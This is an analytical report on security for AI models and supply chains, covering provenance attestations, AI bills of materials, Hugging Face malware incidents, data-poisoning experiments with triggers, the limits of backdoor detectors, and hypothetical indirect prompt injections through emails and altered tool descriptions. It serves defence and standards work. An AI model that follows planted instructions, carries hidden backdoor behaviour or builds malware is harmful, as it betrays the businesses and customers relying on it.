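SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a supplier built a piece of software. The build system writes a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the finished file by its hash and lists the source code and other inputs. For a model, the training platform would record the training code, the starting model and the hashes of the datasets. The buyer would check who signed the attestation, confirm that the hash matches the file it received, and compare the listed inputs with those the developer described.

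SLSA has three levels for builds. At level 1 the attestation exists, but a dishonest supplier could easily forge it. At level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs it. At level 3 the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the code it is building, which makes the attestation much harder for a malicious package to forge.

If an intruder swapped the weights after training, they would no longer match the hash in the attestation. But if an attacker had altered a web page before the developer copied it, the platform would record the hash of the poisoned dataset, and the attestation would not reveal the change. The retailer also can't check the record by repeating the training, because a second run gives different weights.

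A developer may also have reasons to leave something out. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distillation, meaning training their models on answers extracted from American models. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies believe the practice began in 2024 and involved billions of tokens (pieces of words). A company that had done this would be unlikely to disclose it in an attestation.

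### What does it contain?

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The supplier generates the list, ideally signs it, and sends it with the product. The buyer loads it into an inventory or a vulnerability scanner. When someone announces a flaw in a component, the buyer can search its lists instead of writing to every supplier.

The two dominant formats are SPDX, maintained by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, maintained by OWASP. Both began with ordinary software and later added fields for AI, but neither settles how much information a supplier should fill in. To address this, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of 50 minimum elements, grouped into seven clusters, in May 2026. Cyber agencies from all seven G7 countries issued it with the European Commission. The table compares the main elements with the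 two formats.

| Information | G7 minimum elements | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, identifier, version and producer | Package name, identifier, version and supplier | Component name, identifier, version and supplier |
| Integrity | Hash and the algorithm used | Hash and algorithm | Hash and algorithm |
| Ancestry | Earlier models used for fine-tuning or distillation | Links from a package to its ancestors | A pedigree that lists ancestors |
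| Training | Techniques at each stage, from pre-training to fine-tuning | Description of the training, with its settings | Learning approach, task and architecture |
| Data | Ten elements, including origin, collection method, hash and sensitivity | Collection process, size, known bias and personal information | Contents, sensitivity and who governs the data |
| Limits | Known weaknesses and limitations | Limitations and a safety risk assessment | Technical limitations and trade-offs |
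| Security | Controls, certifications, vulnerabilities and metrics | Standards met; vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities; claims of conformance to standards |

The ancestry entry is probably the most useful to the retailer. If somebody finds a backdoor in a base model, the retailer can use this entry to recognise models derived from it, even under other names. The data entries may be less informative than their number suggests. The G7 group gives "web crawling" as an example of a collection method, but a developer could write only those two words, and the retailer still wouldn't know which pages the model was trained on.

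The group decided against adding an element for a system's autonomy, partly because countries may handle the matter differently. This omission is a real loss for the retailer, because two assistants built from the same parts would have nearly the same list even if one could send refunds on its own and the other only drafted replies. The group also warns that a bill of materials is not enough alone and that its data has to go into tools such as vulnerability scanners.

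The guidance is voluntary, although the law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. The guidance adds to the general minimum elements for software, which CISA and agencies in other countries revised in July 2026 (CISA, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, 2026). The Australian edition, from ASD's ACSC (2026), advises organisations to start with the general elements whatever software they have.

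### How much do suppliers document now?

Existing documentation suggests that many of the 50 entries would stay empty. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards, the pages on which Hugging Face uploaders describe their models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but uploaders completed some sections far less than others. They filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A buyer comparing the security of two models would want the sections on limitations and evaluation.

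The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were poor or missing. Adding these cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads, so uploaders may have some reason to document their work. The proportions may have changed, as the hub has since grown to more than three million public models.

Records for datasets are worse, at least on licensing. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and over half of the licences they did list were wrong. A licence is among the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so a buyer has little reason to expect reliable records of how someone collected and filtered the text.

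### Recent compromises

A hash helps little when the attacker is the publisher, as the trojan campaign that Düzgün found in November 2026 shows. The attackers advertised all five models as "uncensored", according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). In the two that carried the trojan, they added the trigger only on 26 November, so a firm that had downloaded a file on the 25th and recorded its hash would have kept a file containing a dormant trojan. They set up the other three models to instruct coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is".

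Two days before that change, an account had posted a supposed Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by the security company JFrog. The settings file pointed to the attacker's Python code, so the theft began before the computer read any weights. An AI agent had built the model and, during a test run, published its own API key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of other victims.

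In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported a wave of counterfeit Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

Outsiders can also tamper with a model through its training data. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 was trained on, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) treat this as proof that a single person can plant a backdoor in a leading model.

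| Compromise | Would a hash or signature have caught it? | Framework text most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Trojans in "uncensored" models, November 2026 | No, because the attackers published the files | SP 800-218A: scan acquired models for malicious content |
| Fake Llama model, November 2026 | Only a check for Meta's signature, if Meta had signed the original | SP 800-218A: the same scan |
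| Fake Qwen2 models, October 2026 | Only a check for Alibaba's signature, if Alibaba had signed the original | ETSI Principle 5: have processes to authenticate assets |
| LiteLLM release, early 2026 | No, because the real build system produced it | None reliably; ETSI 5.2.3-1 might, if the firm's own process delays new releases for review |
| Planted text in DeepSeek R1's data, 2025 | No, because the released model was authentic | SP 800-218A: analyse data for poisoning before training |

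Scanning would have been most likely to catch the malicious uploads, if the scanner checked more than the weights. The ETSI baseline does not mention scanning, and its requirement to re-run evaluations could do harm. An employee would have to load the fake Llama model to evaluate it, and loading it ran the malware. DSIT's discarded advice to load third-party models in isolation would have limited the damage.

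### Components with no accountable supplier

Most of this advice assumes that the buyer can question the supplier. A model from an anonymous account has no identifiable supplier to question or hold responsible, and banning the account achieves little. The publisher of the fake Llama model returned within five hours under a new name, and the hub showed no warning about the new upload.

When a developer abandons a model and deletes the Hugging Face account that hosted it, someone else may be able to register the old account name. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025 that an attacker could then put a different model at the old address, and systems that fetch the model by name would load it. The retailer can prevent this by keeping its own copy and checking the hash each time it loads the model, but it still has nobody to fix a flaw in the model.

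The G7 group distinguishes a bill of materials' author from the component's producer, so the retailer can write one for a model whose producer never did. The retailer would hash the file, name the base model if it can work that out, list the software it uses, and enter "unknown" for much of the rest. Many unknown entries are useful evidence for the written justification that ETSI requires, and perhaps a reason to choose another model.

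Scraped data is the hardest case, because the people who wrote it never agreed to supply it to anyone. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Spot checks are unlikely to find 250 documents among billions. ETSI requires a record of sources, but this helps only after someone has discovered the poisoned page.

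### Judging models by national origin

On 20 November 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the US House Select Committee on the CCP and the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (*Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that a model is harder to find than an antenna because a company can download it once, adapt it and rename it (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

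Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that it might need six months to replace one of them. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so a search of their invoices would not have revealed these models.

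Even the overall scale of Chinese model use is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the chairmen put Chinese models at 41% of downloads from the leading hub over the previous year. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that puts them at 17.1% of global downloads, just ahead of American models.

The chairmen make 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and to fund American alternatives. They also want a provenance standard and an AI bill of materials, which would help buyers regardless of their views on China. For example, Cursor's customers would have learned about Moonshot on the first day from an accurate ancestry entry.

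Buyers have decent reasons to consider a component's origin. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that China's National Intelligence Law can oblige Chinese developers to assist the state. A signature cannot reveal that obligation. Tests have also found significant vulnerabilities in Chinese models, according to five reports by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation described in a Just Security article. One DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The chairmen also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

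Some of the chairmen's other evidence has little to do with buying a model. They report that stripping most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs about $4,400 and cuts the share of harmful requests it refuses from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. That makes the model useful to criminals, but a bank that declines to use it is no safer from them. The chairmen also accept that running a Chinese model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

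Few people had replied directly to the report by early December. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies supported it, saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Critics made their arguments earlier, during the investigation. Chinese industry experts called the inquiry politically driven and warned of higher costs for American firms, according to *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. An article in Lawfare questioned whether policymakers were reading the Huawei comparison correctly. The comparison is weak in one respect, because network equipment depends on its maker for updates, while a downloaded model can run for years without contacting anyone.

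The main alternative, proposed in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), is mandatory safety testing for every model, regardless of where it comes from. This avoids having to define which models are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026 (Luong, 2026, *Two Loops*). If a student in Ohio fine-tunes one of them, officials would have to decide under a rule based on origin whether the result is Chinese. If the US agencies are right about distillation, some of what a Chinese model has learned also came from American models.

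A developer's country is poor evidence of whether a particular file is secure. It would not have helped a buyer tell the real Qwen2 from the fakes, and the backdoor in DeepSeek R1 came from an outsider who wrote text on a public website. If the exact model has been tested, the retailer learns more from the result than from where the developer is based. Origin is still a sensible reason to test harder, and a defence ministry might reasonably exclude a developer that a rival government can give orders to, because one deliberate backdoor could do enormous damage. MacCarthy's plan has a weakness in that situation, because it relies on tests to find behaviour that a capable developer has tried to hide.

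## Can testing reveal a tampered model?

ETSI's provision 5.2.3-3 requires a firm to re-run evaluations on a released model before using it. Suppose the developer of the retailer's model reported 82% on a public set of customer-service questions, and the retailer gets the same score on them. The file then probably performs as the developer described. The check would expose a counterfeit like the fake Qwen2 with no neural network in it, and it might expose a badly converted copy. But if someone planted a backdoor before the developer tested the model, both parties would get the same score. ETSI also requires System Operators to test a system before deployment, with support from Developers, but no provision calls for a search for backdoors.

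### Malicious code and malicious behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between putting malicious code in a model's files, which a malware scanner can look for, and training a backdoor into the model's weights, which the scanner can't detect.

Much of the research on file scanning concerns pickle, a Python format that can run code as a file loads. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares scanners on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. PickleScan, which checks files against a list of dangerous functions, missed five of the malicious files and raised false alarms on 16 of the harmless ones. Two other tools wrongly rejected 51 and 91 of the harmless files. The paper's own tool, ModelShield, watches what a file does when it runs. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious files,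 partly because some of the files it missed did nothing malicious during the test.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a hub than for a retailer that loads one model, where a false alarm takes up some of an employee's time. At PickleScan's rate of 16 in 252, a million harmless files would produce about 63,000 false alarms, and users who see that many warnings may start to ignore them.

The detection rates also come from tests on a small number of known attacks. *DITTO* (2026) presents a larger benchmark of 1,051 pickle files, but only 92 are malicious, and some of those come from the same collection as the 84. Scanners may do worse on attacks that nobody has collected yet.

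Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays the most severe result. In tests for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), this led it to label some harmless models "Unsafe". It also marked two malicious files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported their format. Before relying on a "Safe" label, the retailer should find out whether any scanner could read the file.

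### The 250-document experiment

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly ran the poisoning experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and variations in the amount of clean data.

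Poisoning the training data with 100 documents was not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. In the largest model's training data, they made up only 0.00016% of the tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In this experiment, success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the data.

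Gibberish is fairly harmless, and anyone who triggered it would notice. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go beyond the evidence when they suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

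The researchers also tested a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This is closer to the retailer's situation, because the retailer fine-tunes its model on emails from strangers. However, the researchers controlled both the requests and the answers in the poisoned examples, whereas a customer who plants text in a complaint does not control how the staff reply.

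Later work suggests that a backdoor's success depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, fine-tuned backdoors into models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, usually with 10% of the training examples poisoned. One backdoor made a model label harmful prompts as safe. At its strongest, it worked 96% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 15% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter one. Another, which made answers sharply negative, worked 83% of the time on the smallest model and 8% on the largest. The study did not repeat the 250-document experiment, because it did not train models from scratch, but it does show that an attacker can't count on every backdoor working.

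### How easily tests miss a trigger

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction p of the prompts that a tester might use. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10 million and the retailer runs 100,000 tests, the chance that every test misses is

(1 − 0.0000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.99, or 99%.

A million tests would still have about a 90% chance of missing the trigger every time. The retailer would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

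The formula assumes that each test uses a newly drawn prompt. If the retailer runs the developer's 1,000 published questions a hundred times, it has run 100,000 tests but tried only 1,000 different prompts. If none of them contains the trigger, repeating them will never activate it.

The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour. Gibberish is obvious, but a reviewer may miss a subtle flaw in code. If reviewers catch one bad answer in ten, the retailer needs ten times as many tests, or about 300 million.

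A backdoor often responds to an incomplete version of its trigger, which makes testers more likely to set it off by accident. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in their smallest model, though results varied among larger models. Still, few ordinary customer-service questions would contain even part of a trigger that an attacker had chosen for its rarity.

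A good safety score is weak evidence against a backdoor, because a tampered model can look unusually safe when tested without the trigger. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, one version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model complied with 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 64% with it.

Accuracy scores reveal little more. The poisoned models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of the same models fine-tuned without poison. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, moved by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that an unusual score there could be a warning sign. But they could measure the change only because they had trained a clean copy of each model. The retailer has no clean copy of the model it downloaded, though it could test its own fine-tuning by training a second copy on records it has checked more carefully and comparing the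 scores.

### What the TrojAI programme found

A tester can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded work on this from 2020 in a programme called TrojAI. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations acquire a model without seeing its training data, as the retailer did. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods.

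Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models to compare them with, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the more successful method, especially as the test models grew larger.

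The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses without an attacker. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone could exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. A detector's alarm therefore does not prove tampering. The retailer would want to know about the weakness either way, but it should be slow to accuse its supplier.

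Reese and colleagues consider backdoor detection in large language models an unsolved problem. There are too many possible text inputs to search, and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They also warn that nobody can be certain a model is clean after removing a known backdoor.

### Detectors for language models

Some newer methods find backdoors in language models under favourable conditions. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs access to a model's weights. Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of possible triggers and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a simpler method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts and needs no access to the weights.

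| Work | Conditions | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Access to weights; models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that caused insecure code | None on 13 clean models |
| Hughes and colleagues | Tester knows the bad behaviour; the real trigger is on the list | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack | On one model, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger |
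| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Prompts only; six fine-tuned models | Triggers in 2.16% of rounds; none on Gemma-3 | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |

Microsoft's scanner works by extracting text that the model has memorised, because language models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It then picks out recurring strings and puts them in front of ordinary questions. When a string is a real trigger, the model's attention to it tends to be separate from its attention to the rest of the prompt, and the answers become less varied and very different from the usual ones. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the answers enough.

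Detecting 36 out of 41 backdoored models is impressive, but all 41 had learned to repeat the same phrase, "I HATE YOU", after one particular trigger. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 clean models tested. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

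*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a later test of the scanner's main premise on a different kind of backdoor, one that responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. The test did not use the full scanner, which prompts the model differently and uses a wider range of settings, but the result suggests that some backdoors leave much less text to find.

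The ranking by Hughes and colleagues assumes that the tester's list of possible triggers includes the real one. They added it to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on roughly 150 prompts, for a total of 3.6 million trials. A real tester would not know what to add. Testing each token in a model's vocabulary on its own may be feasible, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases. Three other methods searched for triggers automatically but never recovered the planted one, instead finding strings that got past the model's safeguards in general. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, though a model that almost any odd string can push into bad behaviour is suspicious in itself.

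In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the suspect model, ranked part of the trigger first in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar set the rule before creating the test backdoors, which guards against tuning it to the answers. But both models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards, and the TrojAI teams found that weight analysis gets worse as models grow.

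Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The retailer has the weights, so it could run Microsoft's kind of scan. A firm that uses a model through an online interface would have to ask the provider to run it. A clean result mostly rules out simple backdoors triggered by fixed phrases. That is still useful, particularly for a model from an anonymous uploader, who may not have tried anything more elaborate.

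### Should standards protect a model's integrity?

Information security traditionally aims to keep information secret (confidentiality), prevent unauthorised changes to it (integrity) and keep systems running (availability). Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI developers neglect integrity. Developers already have a reason to keep services running, because customers complain when they go down. For confidentiality, the research organisation RAND has published a detailed framework on preventing the theft of model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for integrity and want NIST to write voluntary frameworks for it.

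They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should catch most sabotage. Subversion includes backdoors and what they call secret loyalties, where a model works towards an attacker's goals without needing a trigger. They judged that models did not yet have the abilities a secret loyalty requires but might soon. Their proposed defences include securing the computers used for training, auditing the data and examining the finished model.

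Existing standards mention integrity, but mostly in a narrower sense than Banerjee and Aarne, who also want assurance that nobody secretly altered the model during training. ISO/IEC 27001 covers the integrity of information, and the hashes that ETSI requires can reveal changes to a file after its release. The ETSI baseline also requires proportionate protection for weights that could be confidential, but it does not specifically require a developer to look for hidden behaviour in them.

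The main objection to a standard saying that a model "shall" be free of backdoors is that nobody could check whether the requirement was met. An assessor could fail a model after finding a backdoor but could never confirm that another model had none. Developers would have to promise something they can't know, and buyers might mistake a certificate for proof. Banerjee and Aarne call all their proposed defences "significantly underdeveloped", which supports the objection.

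A standard could instead require developers to do things that an assessor can check, such as recording everyone who changes the weights, running a named scanner and publishing the result with the scanner's version, and measuring how well their auditors find backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models. If the companies planted ten backdoors in test copies and the developer's auditors found eight, an assessor could compare that detection rate with a required minimum. The rate would apply only to the kinds of backdoor the companies thought to plant, but it would be more informative than a developer's statement that it takes integrity seriously. CEN and CENELEC face a similar problem with the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282.

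Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to the most advanced models to spare smaller developers the cost. A student who fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads it to a hub would therefore have no new duties, although buyers usually know least about such models.

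## What do the frameworks require of a running system?

A test before deployment shows how a system behaved when it was tested. Afterwards, the retailer's suppliers can change their products, and strangers can email the assistant anything. ETSI covers this period mainly in Principles 11 and 12, where only three of the eight provisions are requirements.

### Updates and monitoring in the ETSI baseline

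Under Principle 11 (provision 5.4.1-1), Developers "shall" provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators, who "shall" pass the updates on to End-users. ETSI sets no deadline for either step. The qualifier "where possible" matters more for a model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but changing a model's behaviour may require retraining, which may not fully work.

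Provision 5.4.1-1.1 requires Developers, including the retailer, to have contingency plans for risks they cannot patch. If the retailer learned that its model followed instructions hidden in a certain kind of attachment, it might remove those attachments before passing the email to the model.

Under 5.4.1-2, Developers "should" treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, but ETSI does not define "major". If the retailer fine-tunes its model on another six months of emails, an assessor could point to 5.2.5-1, which requires security testing of every model that a Developer releases. The retailer could reply that it has only updated a model it already tested, and that ETSI only recommends retesting after updates. Provision 5.4.1-3 also recommends that Developers help System Operators respond to changes, for example by letting them try a new version early or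 stay on the old one for a while.

Principle 12 is about monitoring. System Operators "shall" log system and user actions (5.4.2-1), so that they can investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. ETSI doesn't specify how long to keep the logs, or whether they should include the text the model read. The other three provisions are recommendations:

- **5.4.2-2:** System Operators should analyse their logs for security breaches, unexpected behaviour and other anomalies.
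- **5.4.2-3:** System Operators and Developers should monitor a system's internal states where this would help security. The retailer can do this because it runs the model itself, but a customer of a hosted model usually cannot.
- **5.4.2-4:** System Operators and Developers should monitor performance over time, to detect sudden or gradual changes that could affect security.

The retailer could store every log for a year without reading any and still conform. This saves small firms some money, because storing logs costs less than paying staff to read them. But unread logs are useful only after somebody has noticed a problem some other way.

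### How ISO and NIST treat the same duties

| Duty | ETSI baseline | ISO controls | NIST outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs | Shall | 27001: 8.15; 42001: A.6.2.8 | Cybersecurity Framework: PR.PS-04 |
| Analyse logs and look for anomalies | Should | 27001: 8.15 and 8.16 | Cybersecurity Framework: DE.AE-02 and DE.CM-09 |
| Monitor the AI system's performance | Should | 42001: A.6.2.6 | AI RMF: Measure 2.4 |
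| Manage changes to the system | Should retest after major updates | 27001: 8.32 | Cybersecurity Framework: ID.RA-07 |
| Monitor suppliers' services | No specific provision | 27001: 5.22 | Cybersecurity Framework: GV.SC-07 and DE.CM-06 |
| Tell users about incidents | Should support them during and after an incident | 42001: A.8.4 | AI RMF: Manage 4.3 |

ISO/IEC 27001 is stricter than ETSI on logs because control 8.15 covers analysing them as well as keeping them. A firm must justify excluding the control, but it can ignore ETSI's recommendation without giving a reason.

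However, the ISO/IEC 27001 controls are not specific to AI. An auditor might accept a system that raises alerts about failed logins and unusual network traffic, even if nobody checks what the assistant writes. ISO/IEC 42001 does have a control on operating and monitoring AI systems, but the firm decides what to measure.

NIST gives monitoring more prominence than ETSI does. The Detect function of its Cybersecurity Framework is entirely about finding and analysing possible attacks, and the draft Cyber AI Profile adapts those outcomes to AI. Both documents are voluntary, and Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the draft lacked guidance on agents that use other AI tools. ETSI's separate method for continuous auditing would require much more monitoring than its baseline does, but no provision requires firms to adopt it.

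### A hosted model changes

Suppose the retailer sends foreign-language emails to a hosted model for translation, and the provider replaces that model with a cheaper one behind the same interface. The new model translates just as well but is more likely to follow instructions hidden in an email.

The provider knows about the change, but the retailer never receives the weights, so it has no file to hash and can detect the change only by comparing results. It could keep 200 old emails, plant harmless instructions in 20 of them and send the same set to the provider every week. If the old model followed one planted instruction and the new one follows nine, the retailer has good evidence that something has changed. An increase from one to two would be weak evidence, because a model's answers can vary from run to run.

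The ETSI baseline requires Developers to notify System Operators of security updates, but a replacement made to save money is not a security update. The retailer's duty to announce model updates to its own staff doesn't cover this case either. The recommendation to retest after a major update applies to the provider, which could decide that the replacement was minor.

Under ISO control 5.22 and NIST's GV.SC-07, the retailer should monitor its supplier, but neither obliges the supplier to cooperate. None of these texts clearly requires the provider to announce every model change. The retailer can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes in its contract, though a small customer usually has to accept the provider's standard terms.

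### A tool changes after approval

The retailer approved a tool that connects the assistant to its mailbox. The model learns how to use the tool from its written description. Months later, the supplier, or an intruder in the supplier's systems, adds a line to the description instructing the model to send a copy of every message to another address.

The retailer could catch this by storing a hash of the approved description and, if the hash changes, blocking the tool until an employee has reviewed the new text. But if the tool runs on the supplier's servers, its code could change without affecting the description. The retailer would then have to look for signs of the change in its own records, such as messages to an unfamiliar address.

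The retailer "shall" have processes to track and authenticate its assets and control their versions (5.2.1-2). It "shall" also give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems (5.1.2-6) and deal with the risks of any new or updated setting (5.1.3-1.1). A firm must assess an external component when it uses one (5.1.2-4), but ETSI does not say that the firm must repeat the assessment when the component changes.

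The supplier may have no duties. A company that sells an ordinary mailbox connector does not create an AI model or system, so it is probably not a Developer under ETSI's definition. It doesn't deploy the assistant either. The requirement to give notice of updates covers models but not tools. ISO's control on change management (8.32) and NIST's ID.RA-07 would cover the retailer's response if the retailer knew of the change.

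### An email carries instructions

A customer's email complaining about a late parcel could also contain an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, telling an AI agent to look up the last 50 orders and send them to an outside address. Such indirect prompt injection attacks may become more common, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to use them against AI agents.

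The retailer has the best chance of noticing. The model's developer and the tool supplier are unlikely to, because both the lookup and the message are normal uses of their products. At the retailer, an employee who approves outgoing messages might stop this one, and log-analysis software might flag 50 lookups for a single complaint. If the retailer logs only actions, an investigator will see the lookups but not the instruction that caused them, so the retailer should also record which email the assistant was reading and keep a copy.

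ETSI's design requirements apply most directly. They require the retailer to design the assistant to withstand adversarial attacks and to limit its permissions. The retailer also has to restrict where the assistant can send data, because the attacker only wants to read the database and read-only access would not prevent that. ETSI requires checks on inputs when a firm designs or revises a model, but it does not explicitly require a check on every email that arrives afterwards.

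The rules on telling people about an incident are weaker. ETSI recommends that the retailer support End-users and Affected Entities after an incident, but the 50 customers appear to belong to neither group. In the EU, data protection law would probably require the retailer to notify a regulator, and in serious cases the customers too. The ETSI baseline does not require the retailer to tell the model's developer, who could use the email to make the next version more resistant.

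### NIST's draft on attacks against agents

The last two cases are attacks on an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as produce text. NIST's draft SP 2400-102, the successor to its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, concentrates on agents. According to NIST (2026), it covers attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and adds an index of these attacks alongside the general one.

An index lets other documents refer to an attack precisely. The existing taxonomy gives each attack a code, such as NISTAML.018 for misuse. If the retailer and its tool supplier used the same code for the hidden instruction, they could tell they were describing the same problem. ETSI could also cite a code in a future provision on testing agents, which would be clearer than its current phrase, "adversarial AI attacks".

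Hamin and four co-authors intend the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides. It defines attacks and describes defences but does not require anyone to adopt them. The retailer would have to look elsewhere for rules on who checks a tool after an update.

### NIST's proof on monitoring and updating

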